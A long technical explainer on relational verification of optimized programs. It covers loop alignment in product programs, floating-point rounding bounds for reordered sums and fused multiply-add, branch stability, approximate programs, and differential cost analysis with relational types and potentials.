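The product program must represent every pair of runs of the original programs. The merged loop above tests only i < n, which is safe because both loops always make n passes. If the lists could have different lengths, the merged loop might stop before the candidate finished. The tool must therefore either prove that the loop conditions agree or add code that finishes whichever loop still has passes left.

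The advantage is greater when the programs call code that the verifier cannot inspect. *KestRel* (Dickerson, Mukherjee and Delaware, 2025) compares two payroll programs that schedule bonus payments through an outside service. The original recalculates part of the bonus for every employee, and the optimized version calculates that part once before the loop. Under self-composition, the proof needs a detailed specification of what the service does with each payment. In a product program, each pass through the loop makes the same call in both programs, so the proof needs only the assumption that identical calls have identical effects.

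### Why alignment is hard

A product program fixes an *alignment*, the choice of which steps of one program to compare with which steps of the other. For the rounded sum the choice is obvious, since both loops go through the same elements at the same rate. Optimized code is often harder to align.

Suppose the candidate is an unrolled loop that rounds and adds two elements on each pass. If we match the passes one to one, after the first pass i is 1 and i′ is 2, and the totals may differ by an entire element. If we instead match two passes of the reference with one of the candidate, i = i′ again at every comparison. The invariant |s − s′| ≤ i·δ holds as before, and each joint step adds at most 2·δ to the difference. If n is odd, both programs have one element left over, which we handle separately.

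Dickerson and colleagues use a similar pair to explain alignment. Both programs compute 2x² by repeated addition:

```
Reference                     Candidate

y := 0                        y := 0
z := 2 * x                    z := x
while z > 0:                  while z > 0:
    z := z - 1                    z := z - 1
    y := y + x                    y := y + x
                              y := 2 * y
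```

If each pass of the candidate is matched with two passes of the reference, the invariant is y = 2·y′ and z = 2·z′. The loops stop together, and the candidate's last line makes the results equal. With one-to-one matching, the candidate stops when the reference is halfway through. The proof then needs a formula for what the rest of the reference's loop computes, such as y = x·(2x − z). This is much harder to check with a solver because it multiplies variables together.

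Sometimes the right alignment depends on the data. One of Naumann's examples is a loop that adds up a list but skips elements marked as deleted. Two lists with the same undeleted elements in the same order have the same total, but the deleted elements may be in different places, so no fixed ratio of passes works. The natural alignment advances only the left loop when its next element is deleted, only the right loop when its next element is deleted, and both loops otherwise. (If both next elements are deleted, either loop can go first.) The totals then agree at every step.

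A more general loop rule allows this. Besides the invariant, the proof needs one relation for when the left loop advances alone and another for when the right loop does. It must show that each pass preserves the invariant, whether the left loop advances, the right loop advances, or both do. It must also show that whenever only one loop is ready to continue, that loop's relation lets it advance alone. Otherwise the proof could leave out some pairs of runs.

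Another difficulty arises when an optimization moves work from the end of one loop pass to the start of the next. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, use two versions of a program that draws the Mandelbrot set pixel by pixel. The reference resets x and y to 0 at the end of every pixel except the last, while the optimized version resets them at the start of every pixel except the first. Both programs start every pixel from (0, 0), but at the head of the loop, between pixels, only the reference has done the reset. In one short run, (x, y) at that point is (0, 0) in the reference and (5, 0) in the optimized version.

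The obvious invariant, that x and y agree, is therefore false. A correct invariant needs three cases:

- before the first pixel, x and y are 0 in both programs;
- between pixels, they are 0 in the reference and may be anything in the optimized version;
- after the last pixel, they agree.

Some rewrites have no useful alignment of this kind. Olmedo gives an example of two programs that add up i·j for all i up to N and all j up to M, one with the loop over i on the outside and the other with the loop over j on the outside. The totals are equal, but the standard rules cannot prove it because the programs add the products in different orders, so their running totals have no simple relation. Naumann notes that some compiler optimizations reorder an unlimited number of steps in this way and have no obvious representation as a product program.

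Even with a good alignment, someone still has to find the invariant. In another of Naumann's examples, one program computes x! and the other computes 2^x, and the claim is that the first result is larger for every x above 3. Each loop makes x passes. The first multiplies its result z by a counter y that falls from x to 1, and the second doubles its result z′. Requiring only z > z′ after the first pass is too weak, because a pass that starts with y = 1, z = 6 and z′ = 4 ends with z = 6 and z′ = 8. For x above 4, an invariant that doesn't mention factorials or powers is enough: z > 2·z′ from the end of the first pass to the start of the last. The last pass multiplies z by 1 and doubles z′, so z is still larger at the end. For x = 4, the results are 24 and 16, so the claim holds there too.

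Some methods compare two programs' resource use without aligning the programs. Most other relational proofs need an alignment, which either the tool finds or the user supplies.

### Searching for an alignment with KestRel

The number of possible alignments grows quickly because any loop in one program might correspond to any loop in the other, at any ratio of passes. KestRel, a tool by Dickerson and colleagues, stores the possibilities in an *e-graph*, a data structure that represents many equivalent programs compactly by grouping interchangeable pieces of code into classes. If a program has ten places with two equivalent versions each, the e-graph represents all 1,024 programs with twenty pieces of code.

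KestRel starts with the two programs one after the other and applies rules that add alternatives. One rule swaps neighbouring steps of the two programs, which is safe because the programs share no variables. Another merges two loops into one that runs both bodies, followed by *runoff loops* that finish any remaining passes. The merged loop may run one body several times for each run of the other. A further rule unrolls one pass of a loop. Every rule preserves behaviour, so every program in the e-graph is a correct combination of the original two, and a poor choice may be impossible to verify but cannot lead to a false proof.

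KestRel first picks a version with as few separate loops as possible and gives it to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier fails, KestRel runs different versions on random inputs and scores each one. The score is the average of the share of loops that ran unmerged and the share of passes that took place in runoff loops. For the two programs that compute 2x², one-to-one matching with x = 5 leaves five passes to a runoff loop, and two-to-one matching leaves none. The search makes small random changes and mostly keeps those that lower the score, but it occasionally accepts a worse version to escape dead ends.

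The main experiment used the verifier Dafny, which does not find loop invariants by itself. So KestRel collects guesses from Daikon, a program that looks for patterns in observed runs, and adds some built-in ones. It then repeatedly removes the guesses that Dafny cannot prove, until only valid invariants remain.

Dickerson and colleagues collected 31 problems from earlier research, 26 of which contained loops. Most asked for a proof of equivalence, and others asked, for example, for a proof that one result is never smaller than the other. On the 26 problems with loops, Dafny proved:

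| How KestRel combined the programs | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| One after the other | 0 |
| Merged loops, without looking at test runs | 18 |
| Full search | 23 |

The successful proofs with the full search took about 3 to 56 seconds. Every method solved all five problems without loops, which is expected because such programs have a limited number of paths.

The zero in the first row partly reflects the choice of verifier. Dickerson and colleagues rewrote 22 of the problems as C programs with fixed-size arrays and gave them to another verifier, SeaHorn. It proved 12 of them, including seven with loops, with the programs run one after the other, and 16 with KestRel's full search. Alignment still helped, but much less. Dickerson and colleagues suspect that the fixed array sizes made the difference.

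The search was also not fully automatic. Sixteen of the problems needed only the invariants that Daikon suggested, but in other cases the user had to supply hints, ranging from simple equalities between loop counters to facts about how lists behave.

In one of the three failures with Dafny, the proof needed a more complicated invariant than KestRel could find. In another, it needed a merged loop that skips some passes depending on the data, and KestRel's rules cannot create such conditions. The third involved *loop tiling*, which splits a loop into blocks. This gap matters because programmers routinely use tiling in GPU kernels to make better use of fast memory, and AI systems now write this kind of code. The test programs were also small, so the results are weak evidence of how well the search would work on programs with hundreds of lines.

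### Alignments chosen by people and language models

Other recent tools have the user write the alignment, then check it. *Forall-Exists Relational Verification by Filtering to Forall-Forall* (Nagasamudram, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) develops a notation for product programs that supports data-dependent alignment. Its main aim is to handle programs that may give different results on the same input, perhaps because part of the code is unspecified.

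For such programs, the usual statement about all pairs of runs is too strong. Suppose P sets x to an arbitrary integer and P′ sets y to an arbitrary integer. The claim that x always equals y is false, since the programs may pick different integers. A more useful claim, which is true, is that for every run of P there is some run of P′ with the same result, so P never produces a result that P′ could not.

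To prove it, the user adds an assumption to the product program that keeps only the runs where y = x. An assumption that is never true would remove all the runs and make any claim provable, so the tool adds a check that at least one suitable y exists. If P′ doubled y afterwards, the assumption would have to become x = 2·y, and the check would fail whenever x is odd. It should fail then, because P′ could produce only even numbers. Nagasamudram and colleagues proved in Rocq that the method is sound for a simple programming language. Their prototype also succeeded on all the relevant test problems from recent work.

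Language models can also choose alignments. In 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues, models wrote relational proofs, including the invariants, and a separate program checked them.

### History and completeness

The ideas are older than Benton's paper. Naumann's survey traces many of the rules to a 1983 paper by Nissim Francez, which few later researchers cited. Francez also observed that one can run two programs in sequence and use ordinary Hoare logic. In 2004 Gilles Barthe and colleagues rediscovered this idea for security proofs and named it self-composition. Researchers were already interleaving two programs to compare them by the 1970s. Since 2004 they have produced many variants of the logic, including probabilistic ones for programs that make random choices.

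The usual test of whether a variant's rules are sufficient is completeness, which means that the rules can prove every true statement. For Hoare logics, completeness assumes that one can already establish any true facts about the underlying data, such as facts of arithmetic, so it doesn't conflict with the undecidability of program equivalence.

This test is too easy. Nagasamudram and Naumann (2021) point out in *Alignment Completeness for Relational Hoare Logics* that a rule for running the programs in sequence is complete on its own when combined with ordinary Hoare logic. In a logic with only that rule, we could prove the n·δ bound, but only by describing both sums exactly.

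Naumann proposed a stricter standard, *alignment completeness*. If a relational property can be proved by choosing an alignment and attaching assertions to it, the logic should have a proof that uses the same alignment and assertions. For the rounded sum, the logic must allow the proof based on |s − s′| ≤ i·δ, not just some proof of the same bound. Nagasamudram and Naumann made the definition precise and proved alignment completeness results for several alignments.

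Alignment completeness guarantees that the rules can express a good proof once someone has found the alignment and the invariant. It does not help anyone find them or show when the effort is worthwhile. Francez ended his 1983 paper by asking for a formal account of when side-by-side reasoning simplifies a proof, and in 2020 Naumann described that question as still open.

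## Bounding differences in numerical output

The n·δ bound for the rounded sum assumed exact additions, but in floating-point arithmetic every addition rounds too. To bound the effect of reordering a sum, we need a model of how much error a single rounding can introduce.

### The rounding model

Write fl(z) for the number the computer stores when the exact result of an operation is z. The standard model, which Higham and Mary (2019) use in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, is

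fl(z) = z(1 + e), where |e| ≤ u.

The error e varies between operations, and we know only that its size is at most u, the *unit roundoff*. For 32-bit numbers, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives 2⁻¹¹ for the 16-bit format fp16 and 2⁻⁸ for bf16, another 16-bit format that AI models use for weights and intermediate results.

The model holds for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. It fails when a result is too large to store or so close to zero that the format loses digits (*underflow*). When Higham and Mary factorized 1,164 matrices from real applications, underflow pushed the error above the worst-case bound for 25 of them.

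### Two orders of summation

Suppose a program adds three numbers from left to right. The first addition gives (x₁ + x₂)(1 + e₁), and the second gives

((x₁ + x₂)(1 + e₁) + x₃)(1 + e₂) = x₁(1 + e₁)(1 + e₂) + x₂(1 + e₁)(1 + e₂) + x₃(1 + e₂).

So each number picks up one factor for every addition it goes through. In a sum of n numbers, no number goes through more than n − 1 additions, whatever the order. A product of n − 1 such factors differs from 1 by at most

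γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u),

provided (n − 1)u is below 1. Let s be the exact sum and A the sum of the absolute values |x₁| + … + |xₙ|. The computed sum is then within γ·A of s. The textbook *Fundamentals of Computing* (2024) also points out that this bound is the same for every order.

If one program computes ŝ and another computes ŝ′ by adding in a different order, both results are within γ·A of s. By the triangle inequality,

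|ŝ − ŝ′| ≤ |ŝ − s| + |s − ŝ′| ≤ 2γ·A.

For 1,000 numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, (n − 1)u is 999 × 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00006, and γ is almost the same. The two results therefore differ by at most about 0.00012·A. If all the numbers are between 0 and 1, A is at most 1,000 and the difference is at most 0.12. In fp16 the same formula gives a bound of 1.9·A, which is too large to be useful.

Some orders of addition have much smaller error bounds. A program can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. Each of the 1,000 numbers then goes through at most 10 additions, so the error is at most about 0.0000006·A. The result can differ from that of a program that adds from left to right by at most about 0.00006·A, and nearly all of that bound comes from the left-to-right program.

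On a graphics processor, even a single program can give different results from the same input. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) describes code in which groups of threads add their partial results to a shared total in an order that can change from run to run. Fixing the order makes one program repeatable, but *CertiSum* (2026) notes that two programs with different fixed orders can still differ. It avoids this by adding without intermediate rounding, in a wide enough accumulator, and rounding once at the end, so that every order gives the same result.

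### Cancellation

The bound is a multiple of A, not of the sum, so the error can be much larger than the sum when positive and negative numbers cancel. Take the 32-bit floating-point numbers 100,000,000, 5, −100,000,000 and −4.875, whose exact sum is 0.125. Near 100,000,000, representable numbers are 8 apart, so the first addition gives 100,000,008. The remaining additions give 8 and then 3.125, which is 25 times the correct sum. Adding the two large numbers first gives exactly 0.125.

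The absolute error is 3, tiny compared with A, which is about 200,000,000. But the relative error is 3/0.125, or 2,400%, and it grows if we move the last number closer to −5. In general, the relative error is at most γ·A/|s|, and cancellation can make A/|s| arbitrarily large. If all the numbers have the same sign, A/|s| is 1 and the relative error is at most γ. A proof of a fixed relative tolerance for a sum therefore needs a precondition that limits cancellation.

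### Why errors usually grow more slowly

As in the rounded sum, the errors usually partly cancel. If their signs are random, their total grows roughly like √n rather than n. Numerical analysts used this as a rule of thumb for decades before Higham and Mary turned it into a theorem.

The theorem assumes that the rounding errors are independent random variables with mean zero. For any λ > 0, the error in a sum is then at most about λ·√n·u·A with probability at least

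1 − 2n·exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2).

For a million 32-bit numbers and λ = 7, the bound is about 0.0004·A, and it fails with probability below 0.00005. The worst-case bound is 0.063·A, about 150 times larger.

Higham and Mary tested the theorem by multiplying pairs of random lists element by element and adding up the products. With entries between 0 and 1, the error stayed within the bound for λ = 1 in all but one of 5,000 runs, although the theorem guarantees a high probability only from about λ = 6. In fp16, the error for lists of about 1,000 numbers was around 1%, while the worst-case bound could not guarantee even one correct digit.

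They also found two cases where the assumption fails:

- If all the entries in each list are identical, successive additions make exactly the same error until the total passes a power of two. The errors pile up instead of cancelling.
- With 100 million non-negative entries, the running total becomes so large that many additions no longer change it. From about the millionth addition onwards, the errors are negative on average.

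Rounding to the nearest number is deterministic, as sceptics of this approach have long objected. The errors are fixed for a given input, so the probability in the theorem is not a failure rate over repeated runs. Shi emphasizes this in a paper that uses such bounds to test GPU kernels. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) derives a bound that does not require the errors to be independent, but it still assumes they have mean zero. A proof meant to cover every input cannot use the √n bound without such an assumption, because the inputs include lists of identical numbers.

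*Stochastic rounding* avoids the problem by making the rounding random. If the neighbouring stored numbers are 1 and 2, it rounds 1.3 up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7, so the average result is 1.3. Connolly, Higham and Mary proved in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* that each rounding error has mean zero whatever the earlier errors were, which is enough for a √n bound.

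### Through the exact result, or directly

The proof about two orders of summation compared each program with an ideal version that uses exact real numbers, instead of comparing the two programs' running totals. This method needs no alignment between the programs, so it works even when one sums front to back and the other back to front. For ten versions of a program, it also needs only ten error bounds instead of 45 pairwise comparisons.

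Ideally, one first proves that the two programs are equal in exact arithmetic, then bounds each program's rounding error. Proving equality in exact arithmetic is much easier for a solver than reasoning about floating-point numbers. In one case from *Axon* (2026), a tool that searches for faster versions of AI computations, an equivalence check took 247.75 seconds with floating-point numbers and 0.15 seconds with real numbers. Axon proves equivalence only over the real numbers, then tests the numerical results on random inputs. *RESOLVE* (2026) also ignores numerical error in its proofs about GPU kernels.

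*Mechanizing Olver's Error Arithmetic* (2025) lists several tools that use the standard model to bound rounding error with varying degrees of automation, including FPTaylor, Daisy and Gappa. VCFloat2 works in Rocq and covers C programs. In Lean, *FloatLib* (2026) provides floating-point arithmetic with machine-checked theorems about rounding and error bounds.

However, the ideal route counts errors the two programs share. Even two identical programs get a bound of 2γ·A, although their outputs always agree if they add in the same fixed order.

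A more realistic case is a program that averages 1,000 numbers. The reference adds them up and divides by 1,000. The candidate adds them up in the same order and multiplies by a stored value of 1/1,000, which is faster. Comparing each program with the exact average again gives a 32-bit bound of about 0.00012 times the average absolute value. But a direct comparison can use the fact that both programs compute the same total ŝ. The reference then rounds once more, while the candidate rounds twice, once when it stores 1/1,000 and once when it multiplies, so the results differ by at most about 3u·|ŝ|/1,000. This bound is over 600 times smaller, and cancellation in the sum doesn't loosen it, because it is relative to the total that both programs computed.

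So the direct route gives a tighter bound when the programs share most of their rounding steps and differ in only a few places. It requires aligning the programs so that the shared steps match, which is impossible for reversed sums.

### A proof about fused multiply-add

Compilers often make small numerical changes of this kind. Many processors have a *fused multiply-add* instruction, which computes a·b + c with a single rounding, while a separate multiplication and addition round twice, so the results can differ. In 64-bit arithmetic, with a = 1 + 2⁻³⁰, b = 1 − 2⁻³⁰ and c = −1, the exact answer is −2⁻⁶⁰. The fused instruction returns this value, but the separate operations round the product to 1 and return 0.

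In *Towards Verified Compilation of Floating-point Optimization in Scientific Computing Programs*, Tekriwal and Sarracino (2025) proved in Rocq that the fused and separate versions agree within an explicit bound. They worked with the intermediate code of LLVM, a compiler system for languages such as C++, Fortran and Julia. They had to specify by hand that one assignment in the fused version corresponds to two in the separate version.

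Apart from small terms for underflow, their bound adds up two errors:

- the fused result is within u·|ab + c| of the exact one;
- the separate result is within (2u + u²)·|ab| + u·|c| of it.

They also allow for rounding in the subtraction that compares the two results. So the proof aligns the programs directly but bounds their numerical difference by comparing each result with the exact one. The second line is looser than it needs to be, because the final addition's error is proportional to |ab + c|, not |ab| + |c|. When ab and c nearly cancel, as in the example above, the bound is about three times too large.

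The proof covers one piece of code without branches or loops, in 64-bit arithmetic, and assumes that all inputs and results are finite. Tekriwal and Sarracino describe it as preliminary and plan to extend it to loops and conditionals.

### When rounding changes a branch

Conditions are a serious obstacle, because a program whose output jumps at a threshold has no finite sensitivity. Suppose both programs compute a value x and then run

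```
if x ≥ 0.5:  return 1
else:        return 0
```

If the reference computes x = 0.5 and the candidate computes 0.499999, they take different branches and their outputs differ by 1. Titolo, Moscato and Muñoz (2020), in *Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code*, call a condition *unstable* if it can come out differently in floating-point and exact arithmetic. A tighter bound on the difference in x makes it rarer for the programs to take different branches, but doesn't rule it out.

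Some branches are harmless, though. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, use this example:

```
if x > 2:  x := x / 2
else:      x := -5 * x + 11
```

At x = 2 both branches give 1, so moving the input slightly across the threshold changes the result only slightly. Their method proves that a conditional is continuous by showing that each branch is continuous and that the branches agree wherever a tiny change could flip the condition. A solver can often check that the branches agree. If the whole program is continuous, its sensitivity is at most the largest sensitivity along any path. Here the paths have sensitivities 0.5 and 5, so inputs 0.000001 apart give outputs at most 0.000005 apart, even across the threshold. The program that returns 0 or 1 fails the check at 0.5, although each of its branches has sensitivity 0.

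The method proves that a loop's body is continuous, and checks that if a tiny change to the input could make the loop stop earlier or later, the extra passes have no effect. This is not enough for Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths in a network. When two places are equally far from the start, a tiny change can reverse the order in which the algorithm visits them, so a single pass isn't continuous. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat all the tied passes as one group, whose combined effect is continuous.

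The system proved 11 of 13 algorithms continuous, including Dijkstra's algorithm and several sorting methods, but not quicksort. It found the best possible sensitivity bound for nine of the 11. For the Floyd–Warshall shortest-path algorithm, its best bound was exponential in N³, where N is the number of connections in the network, although the true sensitivity is at most N. Users sometimes had to supply loop invariants or mark the groups of loop passes.

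Whether a program is continuous also depends on which output one looks at. A small change in road lengths changes the length of the shortest route only slightly, but it can change the route itself completely.

The proofs assume exact real numbers, but rounding can make the output of a continuous program jump. *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs* (2012) therefore adds a fixed allowance ε to the definition of sensitivity: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K·|x − y| + ε. If the exact program has sensitivity K and the rounded program's output is always within b of the exact output, then the rounded program satisfies this definition with ε = 2b, by the triangle inequality.

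### Stopping near the threshold

When the branches really do disagree, a program can refuse to answer in doubtful cases. Titolo and colleagues built a tool that starts from a specification in exact arithmetic and generates C code with stricter conditions. If the rounding error in x is at most e, the earlier example becomes, in simplified form:

```
if x ≥ 0.5 + e:       return 1
else if x < 0.5 - e:  return 0
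else:                 warn and stop
```

When x is at least 0.5 + e, the exact value must be at least 0.5, so the first branch is correct. The second works the same way. An analysis tool called PRECiSA computes e, and the proof assistant PVS checks the generated program automatically. If the program finishes without a warning, it provably took the same path as the exact specification.

If the reference and the candidate both come from the same specification and neither issues a warning, they took the same path, and ordinary rounding bounds limit how far their outputs can differ. However, the program gives no answer when a value is close to a threshold. It may also stop unnecessarily, because PRECiSA's error bounds are overestimates.

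### Programs that are inexact on purpose

Some programs give up some accuracy to save time or energy, for instance by skipping loop iterations or using less reliable memory. Carbin, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *Proving Acceptability Properties of Relaxed Nondeterministic Approximate Programs*, call these *relaxed programs*. In their language, a `relax` statement lets chosen variables take any values that meet a condition, and a `relate` statement gives a relation that must hold between the original and relaxed runs.

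One of their examples finds the largest element in a column of a matrix, where each read from memory may be off by up to e:

```
if a > max:
    max := a
    p := i
```

The relational invariant is the same as the claim to be proved, that max and max′ differ by at most e. If both programs update their maximum or neither does, it still holds. Suppose only the original updates. Then a > max and a′ ≤ max′, and the new values to compare are a and max′. We have a − max′ ≤ a − a′ ≤ e, and max′ − a < max′ − max ≤ e. The remaining case is symmetric. So the branch may be unstable on every pass, and the error will still not exceed e. The proof does not cover p, the position of the maximum, which may be completely different in the two programs.

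In general, when the two runs take different branches, Carbin and colleagues' rule reasons about each run separately. The proof loses any relations between variables that the branches change and has to re-establish them afterwards. Their second example, the search engine Swish++, needs this rule because the relaxed version shows fewer results under heavy load and so runs its loop fewer times. They proved that it still shows at least ten results whenever the original does. The third example is part of a parallel water simulation that runs without locks, which can corrupt an array. They proved that the relaxed version never writes outside the bounds of another array if the original doesn't.

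The three proofs took 955 lines of Rocq. In *Automated Differential Program Verification for Approximate Computing*, Lahiri, Haran and colleagues repeated them with SymDiff. This tool builds a product program, generates simple candidate relations such as x ≤ x′, and uses a solver to find which combinations hold. The user had to supply only eight extra conditions, such as max ≤ max′ + e.

They also proved *control-flow equivalence* for four small programs, meaning that the approximate version runs the same pieces of code in the same order as the original. SymDiff adds a variable to each program that records the path, then proves that the two records are equal.

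| Program | What SymDiff proved | Conditions from the user | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish++ | Enough search results | 4 | 5.7 |
| Largest matrix element | Maximum within e | 4 | 6.7 |
| Water simulation | No new out-of-bounds access | 0 | 6.7 |
| Replace a character | Same control flow | 1 | 7.2 |
| Selection sort | Same control flow | 4 | 306.7 |
| Bubble sort | Same control flow | 4 | 48.8 |
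| Array operations | Same control flow | 1 | 6.7 |

Control-flow equivalence rules out unstable branches, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the selection sort, the approximation may replace an element with any number as the program puts it into its final position. The control flow stays the same because the program never reads that position again, but the output may not be sorted.

SymDiff does save effort, but its comparison with Rocq is not quite equal because SymDiff's users must trust the solver. All the programs are very short, and neither set of proofs covers termination. Both languages use only integers, so e represents numerical error without any floating-point rounding. This makes little difference for the largest matrix element, because the argument uses only comparisons and subtraction and works equally well for real numbers.

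One can also start from a proof about the exact program and work out how much error the proof allows. *Deriving approximation tolerance constraints from verification runs* (Isenberg, Jakobs et al., 2016) does this for programs that run on approximate hardware. In one example, a program adds 10 to an array index. The proof that the index stays within bounds uses only one fact about addition, that adding 10 to a number from 0 to 989 gives a result from 0 to 999. Any adder that meets this condition is safe for that program, even if most of its sums are wrong.

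## Bounding differences in running cost

Many rewrites are meant to leave a program's results alone and change only its cost. To prove something about cost, one adds a variable to each program that counts the chosen resource. (The count may also go down, for instance when a program releases memory.) The aim is to find a *threshold* t such that, on every permitted input x,

cost(P′, x) − cost(P, x) ≤ t.

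If t is 0, the candidate P′ never costs more than the reference P. For programs that can make arbitrary choices, the definition uses the candidate's highest possible cost and the reference's lowest.

Amazon Science's *Calculating the differential cost of code changes* (2022) points out that this problem is undecidable. The functions A and B from the halting-problem argument show why. If returning 1 costs one unit and nothing else has a cost, then 0 is a valid threshold for A against B exactly when the program that A runs never stops.

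### Why separate bounds are too loose

Both of these programs take a whole number n from 0 to 100:

```
Reference                     Candidate

                              cost := cost + 5
i := 0                        i := 0
while i < n:                  while i < n:
    i := i + 1                    i := i + 1
    cost := cost + 1              cost := cost + 2
```

For n from 0 to 100, the reference's running cost is n and the candidate's is 2n + 5. On the same n, the difference is n + 5, which is at most 105. Analyzing each program separately might give a looser bound of 205, because it would subtract the reference's minimum cost, 0 at n = 0, from the candidate's maximum, 205 at n = 100.

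Here it is enough to keep both bounds as formulas in n and subtract them, but sometimes that fails too. *Relational Cost Analysis* (Çiçek, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that counts the rows of a matrix that pass some test and contain a given value. The candidate searches a row from the front and stops at the first match. The reference always goes to the end of the row and looks for a match on the way back. If each function call has a cost of one unit, searching a row of n elements has a cost between 1 and 3n in the candidate and between 3n and 4n in the reference, so the candidate's cost is never higher.

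However, both programs search only the rows that pass the test. For m rows of n elements, the candidate costs at most 3nm + 7m, when every row passes, and the reference costs at least 4m, when none does. With 100 rows of 10 elements, these bounds are 3,700 and 400, so they allow the candidate to cost 3,300 more. The true threshold is 0, but formulas in m and n can't show this because the size of the matrix doesn't determine how many rows pass.

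### Types that carry a cost difference

RelCost, which Çiçek and colleagues developed, can prove the threshold of 0. It works on functional programs, which use recursive functions instead of loops. In most languages a type describes a value, such as an integer or a list. RelCost's types for single programs also include a lower and an upper bound on cost. Its *relational types* describe two programs together and include an upper bound on the difference in cost. For example, if a pair of functions has the annotation diff(t), then on related inputs a call to the first costs at most t more than a call to the second.

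The rules analyze both programs together. Where the programs have the same structure, the costs of matching steps cancel and the cost differences between their parts add up. Where the structures differ, a rule called *switch* analyzes each program separately and subtracts the lower bound on the second program's cost from the upper bound on the first's.

The proof about the matrix uses both kinds of rule. The two search functions have different structures, so the proof uses the switch rule to bound their difference in cost, which is at most 3n − 3n = 0 for each search. The code around them is identical and tests the same rows, so its costs cancel. The difference for the whole program is therefore also at most 0.

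Relational types can also record how similar two inputs are, which is useful for comparing two runs of one program. A pair of lists might have the type "length n, differing in at most α positions". *Bidirectional Type Checking for Relational Properties* (2018) gives the example of `map`, which applies a function to every element of a list. If that function's cost varies by at most t, two runs of `map` on such lists differ in cost by at most t·α, however long the lists are.

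Merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, is a less obvious case. If one element of a list of length n changes, the cost changes by at most an amount proportional to n. This is because a merge can differ in cost only if its part of the list contains the changed element. There is one such merge at each level, and these merges have lengths n, n/2, n/4 and so on, which add up to less than 2n. Bounding the two runs separately would show only that the difference grows at most like n·log n.

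RelCost becomes imprecise when a proof depends on two different functions returning the same result. Çiçek and colleagues discuss the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes by repeatedly removing multiples from a list. Suppose two versions of the removal function give identical lists at different costs. After the first removal, RelCost can no longer establish that the two programs hold the same list, so it can't relate the costs of the next removal precisely. Çiçek and colleagues deliberately left out reasoning about such equalities to keep the system simple.

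The 2017 proofs were done on paper. *Bidirectional Type Checking for Relational Properties* later gave a way to check RelCost's types by computer. In *Relational Cost Analysis for Functional-Imperative Programs*, Qu, Gaboardi and Garg (2018) built a version for programs that change arrays in place.

### Potentials and anti-potentials

*Differential Cost Analysis with Simultaneous Potentials and Anti-potentials* (Žikelić, Chang and colleagues, 2022) bounds each program's cost separately, but chooses the two bounds together to minimize the difference between them. The method does not align the programs.

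For the candidate, it looks for a *potential* φ, which assigns a number to each point in a run. One can think of φ as a budget that is large enough to pay for the rest of the run. It has to meet two conditions:

- each step lowers φ by at least the cost of that step;
- φ is at least 0 when the program stops.

Adding up the steps shows that the starting value of φ is an upper bound on the total cost. For the reference, the method looks for an *anti-potential* χ, which satisfies the opposite conditions: each step lowers χ by at most the step's cost, and χ is at most 0 at the end. The starting value of χ is therefore a lower bound on the reference's total cost.

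In the example with n and 2n + 5, these functions work:

| | At the start | At the head of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Potential φ for the candidate | 2n + 5 | 2(n − i) |
| Anti-potential χ for the reference | n | n − i |

The candidate first uses 5 units, and φ falls from 2n + 5 to 2n. Each pass of its loop uses 2 units and lowers φ by 2. When the loop stops, i = n and φ is 0. In the reference, each pass uses 1 unit and lowers χ by 1, and χ also ends at 0. Finally, the starting value of φ minus that of χ must be at most t for every permitted n. This difference is n + 5, and n is at most 100, so the smallest t is 105.

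To find such functions, the tool writes them with unknown coefficients. Let φ be p·n + q·i + r at the head of the candidate's loop. Each pass adds 1 to i, so it changes φ by q, and q must be −2 or less. When the loop stops, i = n, so (p + q)·n + r must be at least 0 for every n from 0 to 100. The solution in the table has p = 2, q = −2 and r = 0. Setting p = 0, q = −2 and r = 200 also works, but it gives a starting value of 205 for every n. With that φ and χ = n, the best threshold is again 205. The tool therefore solves for φ, χ and t together, minimising t, instead of fixing φ first.

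The conditions still have to hold for every n in a range, and a solver needs a finite list of equations. The trick is to write the quantity that must not be negative as a sum of quantities that clearly aren't. To show that t − 5 − n ≥ 0, the tool looks for numbers c₀, c₁ and c₂, none of them negative, with

t − 5 − n = c₀ + c₁·n + c₂·(100 − n).

Both n and 100 − n are at least 0 in the permitted range, so the right side is too. Matching the coefficients of n gives c₁ − c₂ = −1, and matching the constants gives c₀ + 100·c₂ = t − 5. The smallest possible t is 105, with c₂ = 1 and c₀ = c₁ = 0. These equations are linear in the unknowns, even when those include the coefficients of φ and χ, so a standard linear programming solver can find the minimum quickly. For costs that involve squares or products, the tool adds terms such as n·(100 − n) to the sum. It limits how many factors each term may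 have, so it can miss a valid bound.

Žikelić and colleagues' main example is a pair of nested loops that call an operation on every pair of elements from two arrays. The new version swaps the loops and raises the cost of the operation from 1 to 2. Swapped loops are very hard to align, but here the order doesn't matter. If the arrays have lengths a and b, the starting values are 2ab for φ and ab for χ, so the difference is at most ab. For lengths up to 100, the threshold is 10,000. By instead using an anti-potential for the new version and a potential for the old one, the method also proves that 9,999 is too low.

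### How well it works

Žikelić and colleagues tested their tool on 19 pairs of C programs with 10 to 20 lines each. It found the best possible threshold for 14 of them, after rounding down to a whole number where necessary, and every run took less than five seconds. For three pairs the threshold was too high: 10,100 instead of 10,000, 197 instead of 100, and 73,896 instead of 0. The tool found no threshold for the other two pairs.

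All five had costs that follow different formulas in different cases. For instance, a loop that counts from m up to n makes n − m passes if n is larger than m and none otherwise. The tool searches only for polynomials, and no polynomial equals this number of passes for all m and n.

These results are weak evidence about how the tool would handle large rewrites. In 15 of the 19 pairs, both versions were the same program with the cost counted in different places, for example on every loop pass in one and only in an inner loop in the other. The other four pairs were equivalent programs with a true threshold of 0. The tool got three of these right, although one was a modified version of the pair on which it returned 73,896. Two of the 19 pairs also needed small manual improvements to the loop invariants.

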